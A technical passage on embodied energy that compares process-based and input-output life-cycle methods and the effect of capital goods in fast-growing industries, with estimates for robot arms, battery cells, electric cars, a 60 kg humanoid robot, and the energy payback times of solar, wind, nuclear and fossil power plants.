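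Machinery makers use little energy themselves, so suppliers account for more of their total. In a made-up economy with two industries, metal producers directly use 20 MJ per dollar of output and machinery makers use 1 MJ. For each dollar of output, machinery makers buy 20 cents of metals and 10 cents of machine parts, while metal producers buy 30 cents of metals and 5 cents of machine parts. The formula gives 7.6 MJ per dollar of machinery. The machinery makers' on-site energy is 13 percent of this, and adding their direct suppliers' on-site energy raises the share to 67 percent.

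### How much process studies miss

In most real economies, each tier is more than half as large as the one before. The ratio between successive tiers eventually settles at the dominant eigenvalue of *A*. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results* (Pomponi and Lenzen, 2018) lists values of 0.71 for the United States, 0.67 for China and 0.39 for Rwanda. If every tier were 71 percent of the previous one, an analyst would have to include six tiers of suppliers to miss less than a tenth of the total. With 100 industries, six tiers contain a trillion supply paths.

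Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, concluded that process studies can miss about half of the total. A companion chapter, Lenzen's *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, estimates this error by treating the full input-output result for an Australian industry as the complete total and calculating how much is missing if the series stops after each tier. The table shows the results for primary energy and the estimated error of the input-output method itself.

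| Industry | Missing with on-site energy only | Missing after one tier of suppliers | Missing after two tiers | Missing after three tiers | Input-output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 17% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Basic chemicals | 59% | 29% | 16% | 9% | 32% |
| Petroleum refining, iron and steel, concrete | 55% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| Glass | 63% | 38% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Coal mining | 87% | 49% | 33% | 23% | 24% |
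| Banking and insurance | 100% | 85% | 66% | 47% | 17% |

Real process studies don't stop at the same tier for every input. An analyst studying steel will follow the coal back to the mine but may leave out the steelworks' accountants. The percentages therefore give a rough idea of how much energy process studies miss, but they can't be used to correct a particular study.

More recent estimates are mostly lower. In *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases for a comprehensive product system*, Agez, Wood and colleagues (2020) used software to look for missing inputs in ecoinvent's processes and filled the gaps from a global input-output table. This raised calculated greenhouse gas emissions by 7 percent for the median process and 14 percent on average. They cite a similar exercise with an Australian database that found increases of 21 to 32 percent.

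One likely reason for the lower figures is that ecoinvent's processes are linked to one another, so its supply chains don't end after two or three tiers. Its gaps are inputs that nobody listed. Agez and colleagues also corrected only the gaps their software could readily identify, and they expected later work to find more. The estimates also use different baselines. A 14 percent increase over the original figure means the original missed 12 percent of the corrected total, while a figure that missed half the total would need a 100 percent increase.

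The error varies widely between products. According to Hagenaars and colleagues, ecoinvent misses 26 percent of the emissions from solar electricity but only 1 percent of those from gas electricity, where most emissions come from burning the fuel. *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis* (Ward, Wenz and colleagues, 2018) found that estimates of the error also depend strongly on modeling choices, including whether the process database covers services. Stricter rules about which small inputs an analyst may ignore made only a limited difference.

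For steel made from ore, adding 7 percent to the earlier figure of 27 MJ/kg gives 29 MJ/kg. If the 27 MJ/kg figure misses a fifth of the total, the true value is 34 MJ/kg. An automated industry might not need all the missing inputs, since some are services for human workers, such as restaurant meals and hotel stays. It would need others in their place, notably computing.

### Averages and prices

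Input-output tables cover the whole economy, but they average over the different products within each industry. Lenzen's example is Australia's ship and boat builders, a single industry whose products range from navy vessels to aluminum dinghies. Machinery is at least as varied. A table that puts cranes and precision grinders in the same industry gives them the same energy per dollar.

The method also assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of a product. Aluminum smelters pay much less for electricity than travel agencies do, so a dollar of their spending buys more energy. Analysts can avoid this error for electricity by recording it in megajoules instead of dollars, but they rarely have physical data for manufactured goods. If a robot's price fell from $100,000 to $20,000 as production grew, an analyst using the same energy per dollar would conclude that its embodied energy had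 fallen by four-fifths, even if its materials had hardly changed.

Imports cause further errors because many tables assume that foreign factories use as much energy per dollar as domestic ones. Lenzen estimated that vehicle assembly, which was part of the Australian industry's work, took about 4 MJ per Australian dollar, while making complete vehicles and parts took about 12 MJ. Applying the domestic average to imported cars would therefore underestimate their embodied energy.

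Individual entries in the Australian tables have errors of 20 to 80 percent, but many of these errors cancel when the entries are summed. Lenzen estimated the error in total energy per dollar at about 10 to 20 percent for most industries. This estimate excludes the effect of different customers paying different prices, because there was too little data on it.

### Combining the two methods

Hybrid methods use process data where good data exist and input-output data for the rest. A tiered hybrid starts with a process study and fills in the missing inputs with input-output data. A study of an electric car might leave out research services and office computers, so the analyst estimates their embodied energy from what the average car maker spends on them. If the process study already includes steel, the analyst must leave it out of this step to avoid counting it twice. Path exchange instead starts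 with the input-output result and replaces the values for the most important supply paths with measured data.

*Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, by Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017), tests the methods on popcorn made in an invented economy with five processes. Because the economy is invented, the correct answer is known, which is never the case for a real product. The calculation is for carbon dioxide, but the mathematics is the same for energy.

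| Method | CO₂ per kg of popcorn (kg) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete process data | 3.55 | – |
| Process data without corn growing | 2.36 | −34% |
| Input-output, with corn and wheat combined | 5.84 | +64% |
| Tiered hybrid | 5.87 | +65% |

The process study leaves out the half kilogram of corn that goes into a kilogram of popcorn, so it misses 1.19 kg of carbon dioxide. The hybrid fills this gap using average emissions for agriculture. But wheat growing in this economy emits five times as much per dollar as corn growing, so the hybrid adds 3.51 kg. When Yang and colleagues made the two crops more alike, the hybrid became more accurate than the process study.

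Pomponi and Lenzen replied that the example was too simple to represent a real economy. Its dominant eigenvalue is 0.12, less than a third of Rwanda's, so very little of the total lies far up the supply chain. They changed the example so that farming needed more energy and machinery and the energy industry ran largely on corn. In that version, leaving out corn misses about two-thirds of the emissions (their paper gives 71 percent).

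Their version is not realistic either. It keeps the original prices, at which growing $2 of corn takes $2.90 of machinery and energy. The eigenvalues of real economies are better evidence that truncation errors can be large, but they don't show that an industry average is a good substitute for a particular missing input, which was Yang and colleagues' point.

For machines, this favors using process data for the metals and the most energy-intensive parts, and input-output data for the many smaller purchases. A poor industry average then affects only a small part of the total. Hybrid studies also need to avoid counting the same inputs twice, but Hagenaars and colleagues reviewed 114 of them and found that 79 percent of those using the simplest tiered approach did not address this problem.

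### Factories and machines

Both methods commonly leave out the energy needed to build the factories and machines used in production, or spread it over decades of output. Hertwich and Jiang (2025), in *The carbon footprint of machine tools and metal working machinery in U.S. manufacturing*, note that process studies usually include the energy to run machines but often omit the energy to make them, mostly for lack of data.

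Some standards encourage analysts to leave out capital goods. Kan and Vieira compared the rules in *Life cycle analysis of horticultural products* and found that PAS 2050, a carbon-footprint standard, excludes capital goods altogether. The European Union's method excludes them unless earlier studies show that they matter. Analysts who include them must spread their impact evenly over their expected service life.

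The ecoinvent database includes capital goods in much the same way. *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation* (Agez, Muller and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a solar-cell factory expected to make 40 million square meters of cells over its lifetime. The database therefore assigns each square meter one forty-millionth of the factory's embodied energy.

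Input-output accounts omit capital for a different reason. Statisticians count the purchase of a machine as investment, a final use of goods like household consumption. The purchase table *A* therefore includes the steel and lubricants a factory buys but not its presses. Södersten and Lenzen point out that the standard formula thus leaves out the effects of making those presses. *Endogenizing Capital in MRIO Models*, a study using a global input-output table, attributes nearly 30 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to making capital goods.

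Economists can correct this by adding a second table, *K*, for the capital each industry uses up per dollar of output. The formula then becomes *d*(*I* − *A* − *K*)⁻¹. But *K* is normally based on depreciation, so the formula still spreads each machine's embodied energy over its service life.

In a slow-growing economy, capital adds only modestly to the energy embodied in most products. *The Environmental Relevance of Capital Goods in Life Cycle Assessments of Products* (Frischknecht, Althaus and colleagues, 2007) quotes a 1979 handbook that put capital's usual share of energy at about 5 percent. Hertwich and Jiang found that capital accounted for 11 percent of the carbon footprint of six kinds of American industrial machinery and tools. *Capital in the American carbon, energy, and material footprint* (Berrill, Miller and colleagues, 2020) put capital's share of the energy footprint of all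 American consumption in 2012 at 19 percent, but that figure counts houses and roads as capital.

These shares would be much higher in an industry that doubled every year. American capital grew by only 24 percent between 2004 and 2019, or about 1.4 percent a year, according to Kennedy's *Capital, energy and carbon in the United States economy* (2022), so most new equipment replaced old equipment. In a fast-growing industry, nearly all new equipment would be for expansion.

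If equipment lasts exactly *T* years and the industry grows at a rate *g*, the fraction of the existing stock that it must build each year is

*x* = *g* / (1 − *e*^(−*gT*)),

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. With a lifetime of 20 years, *x* is 0.05 without growth and 0.69 when the industry doubles every year, almost 14 times as much.

The earlier robot plant embodied as much energy as the robots it made in a year. If the same is true of the factories that build robot plants, the factories that build those factories, and so on, the energy per robot is 6 GJ × (1 + *x* + *x*² + …), or 6/(1 − *x*) GJ. This is the same kind of series as before, but each tier is made up of factories instead of purchased materials.

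| Growth of the industry | *x* | Energy per robot, including all factories (GJ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 6.3 |
| Doubles every 35 years | 0.06 | 6.4 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 0.09 | 6.6 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 0.35 | 9.2 |
| Doubles every year | 0.69 | 19.6 |

Leaving out all the factories would miss 5 percent of the energy in the first case and 69 percent in the last. Including only the robot plant would give about 10 GJ in the last case, half the total. As *g* approaches 1 per year, a doubling about every eight months, *x* also approaches 1 and the total grows without limit, because factories cannot produce new factories any faster, however much energy they have. Economists can calculate the corresponding limit for a real economy, its maximum balanced growth rate, from input-output tables that include capital.

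If *S* includes all these factories, using a published figure that already includes a small share for capital counts some energy twice. The overlap is around 5 percent, which is probably smaller than the truncation error in the same figure.

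## Robots, electric vehicles and battery packs as guides to humanoids

The 6 GJ per robot used so far is based on a round figure of 100 MJ/kg. A life-cycle study of a real humanoid would give a better estimate, but as of late 2026 there appear to be no detailed public ones. The methods are also unsettled. IEEE RAS's *How Green Is Your Robot?* describes a toolkit that scores robots from 0 to 100 on measures such as carbon footprint and energy efficiency, but its developers have not yet decided how to weight them. There is also no standard humanoid to study. Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues (2026), in *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain*, found that manufacturers still use fundamentally different designs.

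Robot arms, batteries and electric cars share many parts with humanoids, and better data exist for them.

### Industrial robot arms

Schneider Electric's *Product Environmental Profile* (2023) covers the Lexium Cobot, a small arm with six joints that weighs about 12 kg without packaging. It contains about 5.5 kg of aluminum, 5 kg of stainless steel, 0.6 kg of copper and 0.4 kg of circuit boards. Making it takes 2,640 MJ of primary energy, or 220 MJ/kg.

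Converting this to delivered energy requires assuming what share was delivered as electricity. If half was, and the power plants were 40 percent efficient, each megajoule delivered took 1.75 MJ of primary energy. The arm would then embody about 1,500 MJ of delivered energy, or 126 MJ/kg. The figure would be 88 MJ/kg if all the delivered energy was electricity and 220 MJ/kg if none was.

Running the arm takes far more energy than the 1,500 MJ needed to make it. Schneider assumes it draws 150 W for 60 percent of the time over ten years, which comes to 28 GJ of electricity, or 19 times as much. Larger arms probably follow the same pattern. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *ABB Robotics leads global effort to standardize measurement of industrial robots’ energy*, the robot maker ABB attributes more than 70 percent of the carbon footprint of its customers' robots to electricity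 used in operation, based on internal studies.

The ratio would be much lower in a fast-growing industry because most of its robots would be new. If an industry doubles every year and retires nothing, its average machine is 1.4 years old. The average arm would have used only about 4 GJ of electricity so far, less than three times the energy needed to make it.

### Battery cells

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes, each a thin layer of powder on metal foil. One electrode, the anode, is usually graphite. The other, the cathode, is typically either lithium iron phosphate (LFP) or a compound of nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC). NMC stores more energy per kilogram than LFP.

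*Future energy demand for automotive and stationary lithium- and sodium-ion battery production* (Ihlbrock, Sehnal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that making a large LFP cell, from the mine to the factory gate, takes about 300 kWh (1,080 MJ) of primary energy for each kilowatt-hour the cell can store.

| Part of an LFP cell's production | Energy (MJ per kWh of capacity) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anode, mainly graphite | 580 | 53% |
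| Cathode | 180 | 17% |
| Housing, foils and other materials | 190 | 18% |
| Cell factory | 130 | 12% |

Graphite dominates because manufacturers make the synthetic kind by heating coke to over 3,000 °C for several weeks. Ihlbrock and colleagues estimate that making it takes 147 kWh/kg, or about 530 MJ/kg, which is more than for the single-crystal silicon in a solar cell. They did not model natural graphite, which takes less energy.

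Making NMC622, a nickel cell with a moderate amount of cobalt, takes roughly 2,000 MJ per kilowatt-hour of capacity, nearly twice as much as LFP. Most of the difference comes from the cathode. Producing refined cobalt sulfate takes 321 kWh/kg and nickel sulfate 72 kWh/kg, so newer cells with less cobalt should take less energy to make.

These are mostly primary energy figures. The cell-factory part appears to be delivered energy, since it closely matches an earlier estimate of the electricity and gas delivered to the factory. Converting the rest as for the robot arm gives about 670 MJ of delivered energy per kilowatt-hour of capacity for LFP and 1,200 MJ for NMC622. An LFP cell that stores 0.17 kWh/kg would embody about 115 MJ/kg. Ihlbrock and colleagues modeled cars with nickel-battery cells that weigh a little over 4 kg per kilowatt-hour, so those cells would embody about 280 MJ/kg.

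In the model of Ihlbrock and colleagues, a new factory scraps 18 percent of its output and has to make 1.22 cells for each good one. As the factory matures, scrap falls to 4 percent and the number of cells to 1.04. In an industry that doubled every year, half the factories would be less than a year old. Recycling would recover little of the energy used to make scrapped LFP cells, because nobody yet recycles graphite on a commercial scale.

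### Why older battery figures were higher

The earlier estimate comes from *Energy consumption of current and future production of lithium-ion and post lithium-ion* (Degen, Winter and colleagues, 2023), which covers the electricity and gas a large cell factory uses, but not materials. The factory uses 20 to 29 kWh per kWh of storage capacity for nickel cells and 37.5 kWh for LFP cells. Previous studies had given 30 to 55 kWh, and some of the earliest estimates were several times higher.

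Many early studies relied on data from pilot plants or factories running far below capacity. Lithium cells are sensitive to moisture, so factories assemble them in dry rooms, which Degen and colleagues found to be the largest energy users. A dry room has to keep drying its air however few cells pass through it. Suppose a factory at full output uses 30 kWh per kilowatt-hour of cells, and half of that goes to equipment that runs constantly. At a quarter of full output, it would use 75 kWh per kilowatt-hour of cells.

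Degen and colleagues assumed that each machine's power use falls in proportion to its output. Their results therefore apply to a heavily used factory and are too low for one that is still starting up.

Older cells also stored less energy. A factory mostly processes sheets of electrode, and Degen and colleagues found that every lithium-ion type they studied takes about 5.2 kWh per square meter of cell. If a square meter stores *a* kWh, then

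factory energy per kWh of capacity = 5.2/*a*.

Their results imply that a square meter of LFP cell stores about 0.14 kWh and a square meter of the best nickel cell about 0.26 kWh, which explains the whole difference between 37.5 and 20 kWh. Storing more energy in the same area proportionally reduces the factory's energy use per kilowatt-hour.

Not all estimates for materials have fallen. Ihlbrock and colleagues used recent industrial data for graphite and concluded that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the carbon emissions from making it, mostly because their figures for the heating step were too low.

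Degen and colleagues expect the factory energy for LFP cells to fall to about 13 kWh per kWh of capacity by 2040, with a range of 8 to 20. The savings would come from heat pumps, larger factories, experience and new methods, such as coating electrodes with dry powder, which leaves no solvent to evaporate. These changes would save only about 90 MJ per kWh of capacity, or 13 percent of the 670 MJ total. Using less synthetic graphite could save more. According to Ihlbrock and colleagues, replacing a fifth of the anode's graphite with silicon cuts the anode's share of the energy in nickel cells from 23–32 percent to 12–15 percent.

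### Electric cars

Ihlbrock and colleagues put the average battery in the smaller half of Europe's electric car models at 53.6 kWh, with 235 kg of cells. The estimate below is for a car with these cells that weighs 1,400 kg without them. It uses the earlier figures for metals from ore and 21 MJ/kg, from Sullivan and colleagues' model, for making parts and assembling the car. The masses of the materials are assumed, as are the figures of 60 MJ/kg for plastics, rubber and glass, and 1,000 MJ per kilowatt-hour for nickel cells with less cobalt than NMC622.

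| Part | Mass (kg) | Embodied energy (GJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and iron | 900 | 24 |
| Aluminum | 170 | 14 |
| Copper | 40 | 1.5 |
| Plastics, rubber and glass | 280 | 17 |
| Electronics | 10 | 7 |
| Making parts and assembling the car | – | 29 |
| Battery cells | 235 | 54 |
| Total | 1,635 | 147 |

The car's embodied energy is 90 MJ/kg. Its battery cells make up 14 percent of its weight and 36 percent of its embodied energy. With LFP cells, the car's total embodied energy would be about 129 GJ, or 75 MJ/kg, and the cells would account for 28 percent of it.

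### An estimate for a 60 kg humanoid

The design here is the 60 kg humanoid whose electronics were estimated earlier, with a 2 kWh battery. IDTechEx's *Trends and Outlook for Actuators* (2026) analyzed more than 50 humanoids and prototypes and found that they typically have 31 actuators, the units that move the joints, not counting those in the hands. These actuators make up about 56 percent of a robot's weight, or 34 kg for this design.

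An electric actuator usually combines a motor with a gearbox, because a small motor turns fast but with little force. According to Bezold and colleagues, many joints use strain wave gears, in which a rotating oval plug bends a thin, toothed steel ring so that it meshes with a rigid outer ring. These gears are compact and have almost no play, but the thin ring must be made precisely and can fatigue. Other joints use planetary gears or screws. Screws need high-precision grinding, and a shortage of suitable grinding machines limits their production.

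Nearly all the motors contain permanent magnets. Argus Media cites industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kg of rare-earth magnets per humanoid. About 30 percent of such a magnet is rare-earth metal, which takes much more energy to separate and refine than iron does.

| Part | Mass (kg) | Low (MJ) | Central (MJ) | High (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gears, screws and bearings | 14 | 700 | 1,540 | 2,800 |
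| Motor cores and windings | 10.5 | 470 | 580 | 840 |
| Magnets | 3.5 | 350 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Aluminum frame and actuator housings | 13 | 1,500 | 1,690 | 3,250 |
| Plastic shell | 3 | 240 | 270 | 300 |
| Battery | 10 | 1,500 | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| Electronics | 2 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| Hands, wiring and cooling | 4 | 240 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Final assembly | – | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Total | 60 | 6,400 | 9,560 | 15,590 |

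The central estimate is 9.6 GJ (159 MJ/kg), with a range from 6.4 GJ (107 MJ/kg) to 15.6 GJ (260 MJ/kg). The masses are assumptions, except those of the actuators and magnets, which follow the industry figures.

For gears, the central and high values are the earlier figures for a ground steel part, about 110 MJ/kg if the factory remelts its scrap and 200 MJ/kg if it does not. The low value, 50 MJ/kg, is for parts that need little grinding. For aluminum, the low value is for castings similar to car wheels, and the high value applies if 60 percent of the metal becomes scrap that nobody remelts.

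The magnets' energy per kilogram is the least certain of any item's, and the values of 100, 200 and 400 MJ/kg are guesses, but doubling the central value would add only 7 percent to the robot's total.

The low battery value is for LFP cells, which would make the robot about 3 kg heavier. The central value is based on 1,000 MJ per kilowatt-hour, the same as for the car, and the high value is for NMC622 cells. All three include about 170 MJ for the battery's casing. The low estimate for assembly is 5 MJ/kg, the same as in a car plant. The central estimate is 10 MJ/kg and the high estimate is 20 MJ/kg.

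Machining accounts for much of the 6 GJ gap between the central and high totals. Gears and aluminum parts together contribute almost half of that gap. Gears and the battery contribute the most to the gap between the central and low totals.

The low and high totals assume every item is at its extreme at once. The range would narrow to about 8.3 to 12 GJ if the errors were independent, but they are probably correlated, because a small factory with slow machines would use more energy for the gears, frame, hands and assembly alike. A young industry might therefore start near the high total and move down as it grew.

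None of these totals include the energy used to build the factories. They also rely mostly on process-based data. If those data miss a fifth of the energy, the central figure should be 12 GJ.

The earlier figure of 6 GJ is thus slightly below the low estimate. One kilowatt of continuous power would take about 111 days to supply the energy for a 9.6 GJ robot, compared with 70 days for a 6 GJ robot. This is still less than a third of the year that the same kilowatt needs, in the earlier example, to supply the energy used to build its own power plant.

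### How well the comparisons fit

At the car's 90 MJ/kg, a 60 kg humanoid would embody 5.4 GJ, little more than half the central estimate. Cells make up 14 percent of the weight in both, so the battery does not explain the gap. The car embodies about 67 MJ/kg without its cells, and the humanoid about 147 MJ/kg without its battery.

Much of a car is plain steel shaped by fast presses and rolling mills. The humanoid has proportionally more aluminum and precision gearing, and electronics make up 3.3 percent of its weight, compared with 0.6 percent for the car. Electronics add about 30 MJ/kg to the embodied energy of the humanoid without its battery, but only 5 MJ/kg to that of the car without its cells.

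The robot arm is a closer match to the humanoid. It has joints with motors and gears, a metal structure, and almost the same share of electronics. Applying the arm's 126 MJ/kg to the humanoid's 50 kg of non-battery mass and adding 2.2 GJ for the battery gives 8.5 GJ, which is 11 percent below the central estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of electricity in the arm's production is uncertain and the total could be anywhere from 6.6 to 13.2 GJ.

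The arm also differs from a humanoid in ways that would raise the humanoid's embodied energy. Industrial arms usually need a separate control cabinet, which Schneider's list of materials does not appear to include. A walking robot also has to carry its own weight, unlike an arm bolted to a bench. Bezold and colleagues note that makers can reduce weight with magnesium, titanium and carbon fiber. These materials generally take more energy per kilogram to produce than steel, so a lighter robot could have more embodied energy than a heavier one.

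Car production is probably a better guide to how humanoids could be manufactured than to what they contain. Makers of car parts already produce gears and motors by the million. If humanoid factories reached similar volumes, the energy they use for machining and assembly might approach the low estimate.

### Electricity use and wear

A humanoid that averages 300 W day and night uses 9.5 GJ of electricity a year, almost exactly the energy it took to make. It would take two years to use that much at 150 W, and six months at 600 W.

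A humanoid working around the clock would quickly wear out its battery. At 300 W, a 2 kWh battery lasts less than seven hours on a charge. Bezold and colleagues list one model, Ubtech's Walker 2, that can swap its own batteries. Swapping avoids waiting for a charge, but the robot still uses the equivalent of 3.6 full battery cycles a day, or about 1,300 a year. Degen and colleagues give lithium-ion cells a life of 1,000 to 6,000 cycles, so each 2 kWh of battery would last between nine months and four and a half years of continuous use.

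Replacing a 2.2 GJ battery every nine months takes 2.9 GJ a year, equivalent to a wear rate of 30 percent a year for the whole robot. If the battery lasts 6,000 cycles, the rate falls to 5 percent. LFP cells could save energy both because they take less energy to make than nickel cells and because they generally last longer. Robots that stay at one workstation could run from a cable instead of a battery.

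Joints wear out too. Bezold and colleagues found in their tests that the actuators of typical two-legged robots wear significantly, which makes their movements less precise. The actuators in the central estimate, including their housings, embody about 3.6 GJ. Replacing them all every three years would take 1.2 GJ a year, equal to about an eighth of the electricity the robot uses.

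## Energy payback times of power plants, storage and grids

In the examples so far, a power plant takes a year to generate the energy used to build it. That is about right for a solar plant in a sunny place, but it rises to roughly two years if the plant also has to keep factories running at night and in winter.

### Solar plants

The energy payback time of solar systems is now about one year, depending on location, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.0 year for single-crystal silicon panels and 0.8 years for panels made with cadmium telluride, a semiconductor deposited on glass as a thin film. These figures are for 3-kilowatt systems without storage, on European roofs that receive 1,331 kWh of sunlight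 per square meter a year. The panels last 30 years, and the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, last 15.

Two years earlier, Frischknecht (2022) had reported energy payback times of 1.2 and 0.9 years for the same two types in *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*. A meta-analysis by Bhandari and colleagues (2015) had found averages from 1.0 year for cadmium telluride to 4.1 years for single-crystal silicon, so most of the improvement since then has been in silicon.

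Part of this fall reflects published studies catching up with the industry. Resilience's *EROEI estimates show PV to be a fully mature technology* gives a similar average of 3.9 years for single-crystal panels, but notes that published research lagged about seven years behind the industry. The rest is a real drop in payback times. Philipps and Warmuth report that the efficiency of commercial silicon panels rose from about 17 percent to almost 25 percent in ten years. If a square meter of panel still took the same energy to make, this gain alone would cut the payback time by almost a third. Manufacturers also use much less silicon per watt.

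The table shows where the energy goes in a large ground-mounted plant. The first six rows use data from Stucki and colleagues. The wafers in their data are 160 micrometers thick, and sawing and other losses use up another 60 micrometers, so a square meter takes about 0.51 kg of silicon crystal. The other rows are rough estimates that assume 8 kg of glass, 1.5 kg of aluminum and 8 kg of steel per square meter.

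| Part of the plant | Delivered energy (MJ per m² of panel) |
|---|---|
| Making metallurgical-grade silicon | 22 |
| Purifying it to polysilicon | 118 |
| Growing crystals | 25 |
| Sawing wafers | 10 |
| Making cells | 35 |
| Assembling panels | 13 |
| Glass | 100 |
| Aluminum frame | 150 |
| Plastics, chemicals, silver and carbon | 175 |
| Steel supports | 255 |
| Inverters, transformers and cables | 150 |
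| Transport and installation | 50 |
| Total | about 1,100 |

The six silicon steps use only a fifth of the total energy, so halving the energy for silicon would shorten the payback time by only about a tenth. Ordinary metal, glass and plastic now account for a larger share. Within the silicon steps, purification takes more than half the energy. Growing crystals takes 49 MJ/kg in these data, less than half the earlier figure for silicon.

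Cadmium telluride panels avoid the silicon steps. Stucki and colleagues give 19 to 23 kWh per square meter for manufacturing them, compared with about 62 kWh for the whole silicon chain. But tellurium is mainly a by-product of copper production, so its supply could not easily double every year.

IEA PVPS's *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) updates the silicon data with assessments of 83 factories, which manufacturers submitted to compete for French solar contracts. Because the French government favors panels with low emissions, these factories may be cleaner than average. Some figures fell, but the electricity listed for making TOPCon cells, the most common type today, rose from 9.7 kWh per square meter in the 2024 data to between 16.6 and 19.9 kWh in Stucki (2026), *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*. The higher figures come from a study of manufacturing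 costs in 2018, so they may be out of date. Using them would add only 2 to 3 percent to the total in the table.

### How the primary-energy convention shortens payback

Suppose a solar plant takes 20 GJ of primary energy to build per kilowatt of rated power and generates 5.4 GJ of electricity per kilowatt each year. Its energy payback time is 1.3 years if analysts credit it with the fuel that plants with 35 percent efficiency would have burned to generate the same electricity. The payback time is 3.7 years if the plant's own electricity has to replace all 20 GJ, joule for joule.

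As in the earlier example of a solar installation, the payback time for a self-sufficient base lies between these extremes. It depends on *q*, the share of the delivered energy that arrived as electricity, and *η*, the efficiency of the power plants that generated it:

delivered energy = primary energy / (*q*/*η* + 1 − *q*).

| Share of delivered energy that was electricity | Delivered energy (GJ) | Payback time (years) |
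|---|---|---|
| All | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Two-thirds | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| One-third | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| None | 20.0 | 3.7 |

Real solar plants probably fall between the two middle rows, because silicon and aluminum producers use mostly electricity while glassmakers and steelworks burn mostly fuel. The calculation assumes that a megajoule of electricity can replace a megajoule of fuel. Where it can replace more, as it might in hydrogen steelmaking, the payback time would be shorter.

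The same conversion applies to the rooftop systems of Stucki and colleagues. They put the fossil energy used for solar power at 0.44 MJ per kilowatt-hour, or 12.9 GJ per rated kilowatt over 30 years. Each kilowatt generates 3.5 GJ a year, so the one-for-one payback time is 3.7 years instead of the published 1.0. If between one-third and two-thirds of the delivered energy was electricity, the system embodies 5.8 to 8.0 GJ of delivered energy per kilowatt. At a sunny site that yields 4.9 GJ a year, its payback time would be 1.2 to 1.6 years. The materials table gives 1.1 years for the same site.

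A fast-growing base would have a slightly shorter payback time because its panels would be new. Stucki and colleagues assume that panels lose 0.7 percent of their output each year, which reduces average output over 30 years by about a tenth. They also include a replacement inverter after 15 years, which a young base would not need yet. A reasonable estimate of the payback time at a sunny site is therefore 1.2 years.

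The convention also distorts comparisons between countries. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports Fraunhofer ISE's estimates for the same Chinese-made panel on roofs around the world, which range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. India is sunnier than Canada, but not three times as sunny, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the grids. India burns a lot of coal to make electricity, so a megajoule of solar power saves more primary energy there than in Canada, which gets most of its electricity from dams. Only the difference in sunlight would matter to a self-sufficient base.

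### Wind and nuclear plants

Manufacturers of onshore wind turbines usually report energy payback times of six months to a year for turbines with lifetimes of 20 years or more. A rough calculation in delivered energy gives a similar result. Suppose a 4-megawatt turbine has a 350-tonne steel tower, 180 tonnes of machinery and 65 tonnes of blades, and its foundation contains 1,800 tonnes of concrete and 90 tonnes of steel. These parts embody about 32,000 GJ, assuming 35 MJ/kg for the tower, 50 for the machinery, 100 for the blades, 1 for the concrete and 30 for the reinforcing steel. Cables, transport and installation might bring the total to 36,000 GJ. If the turbine averages 35 percent of its rated power, it generates 44,000 GJ a year and recovers that energy in ten months. At a windier site where it averages 45 percent, it takes less than eight months.

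The primary-energy convention affects a wind turbine's embodied energy less than a solar panel's, since most of the turbine's comes from coal burned to make steel. But it affects the energy credited to their output equally. Converting the turbine's electricity to primary energy at 35 percent efficiency would shorten its payback time from ten months to about four or five.

A nuclear plant has a much shorter energy payback time because it produces so much power for its mass. A one-gigawatt reactor of a 1970s design contains roughly 200,000 tonnes of concrete and 40,000 tonnes of steel. At 1 MJ/kg for concrete and 50 MJ/kg for finished steel parts, these materials embody 2.2 million GJ. Even if the other equipment and the construction work doubled this total, the plant would generate that much energy in about eight weeks at 90 percent of full power. Kessides and Wade's Japanese data gave about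 six weeks.

The reactor also needs enriched uranium, and the method of enrichment explains some of the disagreement between nuclear life-cycle studies. Enriching a year's fuel with centrifuges takes about 0.1 percent of the electricity the fuel will generate. The older method, gaseous diffusion, took nearly 5 percent, or about 17 days of the plant's output every year.

### Why fossil plants look so fast

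A modern gas plant embodies even less energy than a nuclear plant for the same output. If it embodies 0.5 GJ per kilowatt and averages 85 percent of full power, its energy payback time is about a week. But at 60 percent efficiency it burns 1.7 MJ of gas for each megajoule of electricity, so it would never pay back if analysts counted the gas as an investment.

IEA PVPS's *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (Raugei et al., 2021) gives an example for coal. A kilogram of coal contains 25.2 MJ and yields 8.6 MJ of electricity. Mining, processing and delivering it takes 2.3 MJ of primary energy, and its share of the energy used to build and dismantle the power plant is 0.11 MJ.

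| What counts as an investment | Energy invested (MJ) | EROI |
|---|---|---|
| The power plant only | 0.11 | 78 |
| The plant and the fuel supply | 2.41 | 3.6 |
| The plant, the fuel supply and the coal itself | 27.6 | 0.3 |

Raugei uses the middle row because he counts as investment only energy that people could have used for something else, and coal still in the ground isn't available to use. By the same reasoning, a self-sufficient base can take in coal from outside, just as it takes in sunlight and ore. But the base would have to double its mines, wells and pipelines as fast as its power plants, and a payback time for the plant alone does not include them.

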